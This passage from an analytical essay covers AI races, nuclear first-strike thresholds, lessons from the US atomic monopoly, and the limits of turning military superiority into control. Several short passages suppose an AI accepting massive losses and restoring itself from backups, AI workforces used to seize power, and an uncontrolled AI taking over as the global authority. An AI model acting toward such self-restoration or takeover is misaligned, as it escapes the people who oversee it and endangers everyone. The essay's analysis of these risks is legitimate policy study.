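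Tan's full formula can represent this by letting the second state keep a share S of the prize. The threshold for going first is then I / ((1 − 2S)π). If S is 40 percent, the threshold rises from 20 to 100, and if S reaches half, neither state gains by going first. Surviving nuclear weapons could therefore weaken the race without ending it, since a prize of 500 would still be well above 100.

### Who bears the losses

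The size of D depends on whose losses the decision-maker cares about. Pimpale notes that dictators and terrorists may care little about their people's lives, or even their own. A commenter on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* suggested that an AI might accept far more damage than any human government. It could restore destroyed copies of itself from backups, so it might be willing to lose 99 percent of its own side if the enemy lost everything. If the surviving machines doubled in number every year, they would regain their original numbers in less than seven years.

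According to the post's author, how large a lead must be to count as decisive depends on the attacker. An attacker that thinks mostly about the distant future and can easily rebuild would strike with only a small lead. A democracy that values its citizens would first need to be almost certain of winning with almost no losses.

An AI might not recover as easily as the commenter supposed. Copies of software are easy to store, but they can't run without chips and electricity. If the surviving 1 percent did not include a chip factory, the machines would not double every year. A rival AI could hide backups too, and the attacker would have to find all of them, which might be as hard as finding every submarine. Two such systems could do each other enormous damage without either one winning.

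A human government might also come to accept more damage if machines did most of its country's work and fighting. Rulers now need people to run factories and serve in the army. The post's author worries that a ruler who no longer needed them would have less reason to protect them. If this ruler counted only a tenth of the losses in the first row of the table, the prize needed to justify a strike at even odds would fall from 1,020 to 120. The author thinks such a ruler would be more likely to take risks in disputes over resources, such as territory on the Moon, than to start a war of conquest.

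No country is close to that degree of automation, and rulers have other reasons to avoid a nuclear war. Their wealth and families may be in the cities that an enemy would destroy. The officers who would carry out an attack have families there too, and they could refuse to do it unless the forces were automated.

A country could also win while most of its citizens lost. Fearon cites research by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar on how a head of state, a military official or the leader of an AI project might build an AI workforce loyal only to them and use it to seize power. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime "unshakable". Americans who hope the United States will win therefore have reason to ask which Americans would control the AI.

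### From military superiority to political control

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. Japan surrendered within days of the second bombing, although the Soviet Union had also just declared war on it. The monopoly gave Washington much less power over the Soviet Union, which tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. Winter-Levy says that American leaders held back from attacking because they thought the public would not accept it, and because they did not want another war or to look like the aggressor.

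The American advantage outlasted the monopoly, because the Soviet Union needed several more years to build enough bombs and the aircraft to deliver them. Pimpale writes that several hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war in this period, but the idea never went further than a strategy exercise. President Dwight Eisenhower objected to the number of people who would die, saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

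In Tan's formula, a moral objection like this belongs in I, because it applies even if the strike succeeds. If I rises from 10 to 500, the prize needed to justify a strike at 99 percent confidence rises from 20 to 515. More accurate weapons could weaken this restraint by reducing the deaths from a strike on a rival that has not dispersed its forces. Pimpale thinks countries already accept tens of thousands of deaths when they start wars.

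The American nuclear monopoly is only a partial guide to what a state leading in AI would do. The United States had few bombs at first, and the Soviet army might have invaded western Europe in response to an attack. A state that could disarm its rival and stop an invasion would be in a much stronger position than the United States was in 1948.

The leading state might not know how long its advantage would last. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, according to Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, some senior officials in Washington did not believe that the American nuclear monopoly was over. A breakthrough in a rival's AI would leave no such trace. A state that feared its AI advantage was about to end might rush to use it or wait too long.

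Vietnam and Afghanistan show that a stronger state may gain little political control even when it uses force. Despite American technology, North Vietnamese forces took Saigon in 1975, and the Taliban retook Kabul in 2021 after twenty years of fighting.

Even after a successful first strike, a disarmed nuclear state would still have scientists who knew how to build new weapons. Fearon thinks the effects of a cyberattack on a rival's arsenal or communications would probably be temporary. To make the result last, the attacker would have to occupy the country, install a friendly government or keep threatening to attack again.

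Yet the Allies did occupy Germany and Japan after 1945 and replace their governments. Both countries had suffered total defeat, which the United States never inflicted on North Vietnam or the Taliban. AI might also make an occupation easier, because cameras and robots could do some of the soldiers' work. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the only country with superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But the Spaniards fought alongside large armies of Indigenous allies, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders, so better weapons do not fully explain that conquest.

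Pimpale's definition of victory does not require the leading state to govern anyone. He argues that a state able to disarm its rivals "could credibly threaten to win just about any war", and so could reshape the balance of power without attacking. Goldstein and Salib imagine such a state demanding tribute or annexing territory.

These threats work only if the leader can reveal its capabilities. Pimpale separates public capabilities, which remain useful when others know about them, from covert ones, which do not. A missile shield is public, while knowing where a rival's submarines are is mostly covert, because the rival would move or disguise them if it found out. A leader with such a secret would have trouble using it to make demands. It could attack, or say nothing and hope the rival did not notice.

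### Settling for security

The Modern War Institute essay quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who argued in 1946 that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars and would now be to prevent them. Frelinger and Mueller take a similar view of AI. They say the United States should try to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and keep as many options open as it can, and that their proposal is not a strategy for winning the race.

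*Demonstrating Restraint* considers how the United States could promise not to use an AI lead to threaten another country's survival. It argues that this would serve American interests, because a frightened rival might start a war to prevent that lead. The rival's fear depends on how likely it thinks it is that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would get one, and that the United States would use it to destroy or subjugate others. If the rival puts these chances at 50, 50 and 40 percent, it sees a 10 percent chance of being destroyed or subjugated. A promise that cut the last estimate to 20 percent would lower that chance to 5 percent, which might be enough to prevent a war.

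The rival would have good reasons to doubt the promise. A dominant state could break it with little to fear, a later president might want different things from the one who made it, and power might change what the same president wanted. *Demonstrating Restraint* therefore looks for commitments that would be hard to reverse. One idea is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how AI models behave. Such rules would reassure a rival only if it could check that the United States was using those same models in its secret work too.

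A state that chose security over domination would also have to accept that rivals could still destroy its cities. The United States accepted this at several points in the Cold War, when it designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

### When no state wins

Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win a race to superintelligence, and that both sides could lose. No authority exists above states. A state with a decisive advantage could become that authority, but if it lost control of its AI, the AI might take that position instead. The state would then lose its independence along with everyone else, even though it had finished the race first.

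A government that cares only about finishing first can make its own victory less likely. Suppose it has a 60 percent chance of building superintelligence before its rival, and whoever builds it has an 80 percent chance of keeping control of it. If winning requires both, the government has a 48 percent chance of winning, its rival has a 32 percent chance, and there is a 20 percent chance that nobody wins. Cutting back on safety testing might raise the government's chance of finishing first to 70 percent but lower its chance of keeping control to 60 percent, which would reduce its chance of winning to 42 percent. If the rival cuts back as well, the chance that nobody wins doubles to 40 percent.

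These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much a faster race would reduce safety. But they show why the two governments might cooperate even if each wants to dominate the other. *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*, a chapter in the same collection as Fearon's, argues that Washington and Beijing should each want the other to keep control of its AI, just as each would rather the other kept its nuclear weapons secure. A government that is behind might therefore have good reason to share a safety technique with the leader, even though this could help the leader finish first.
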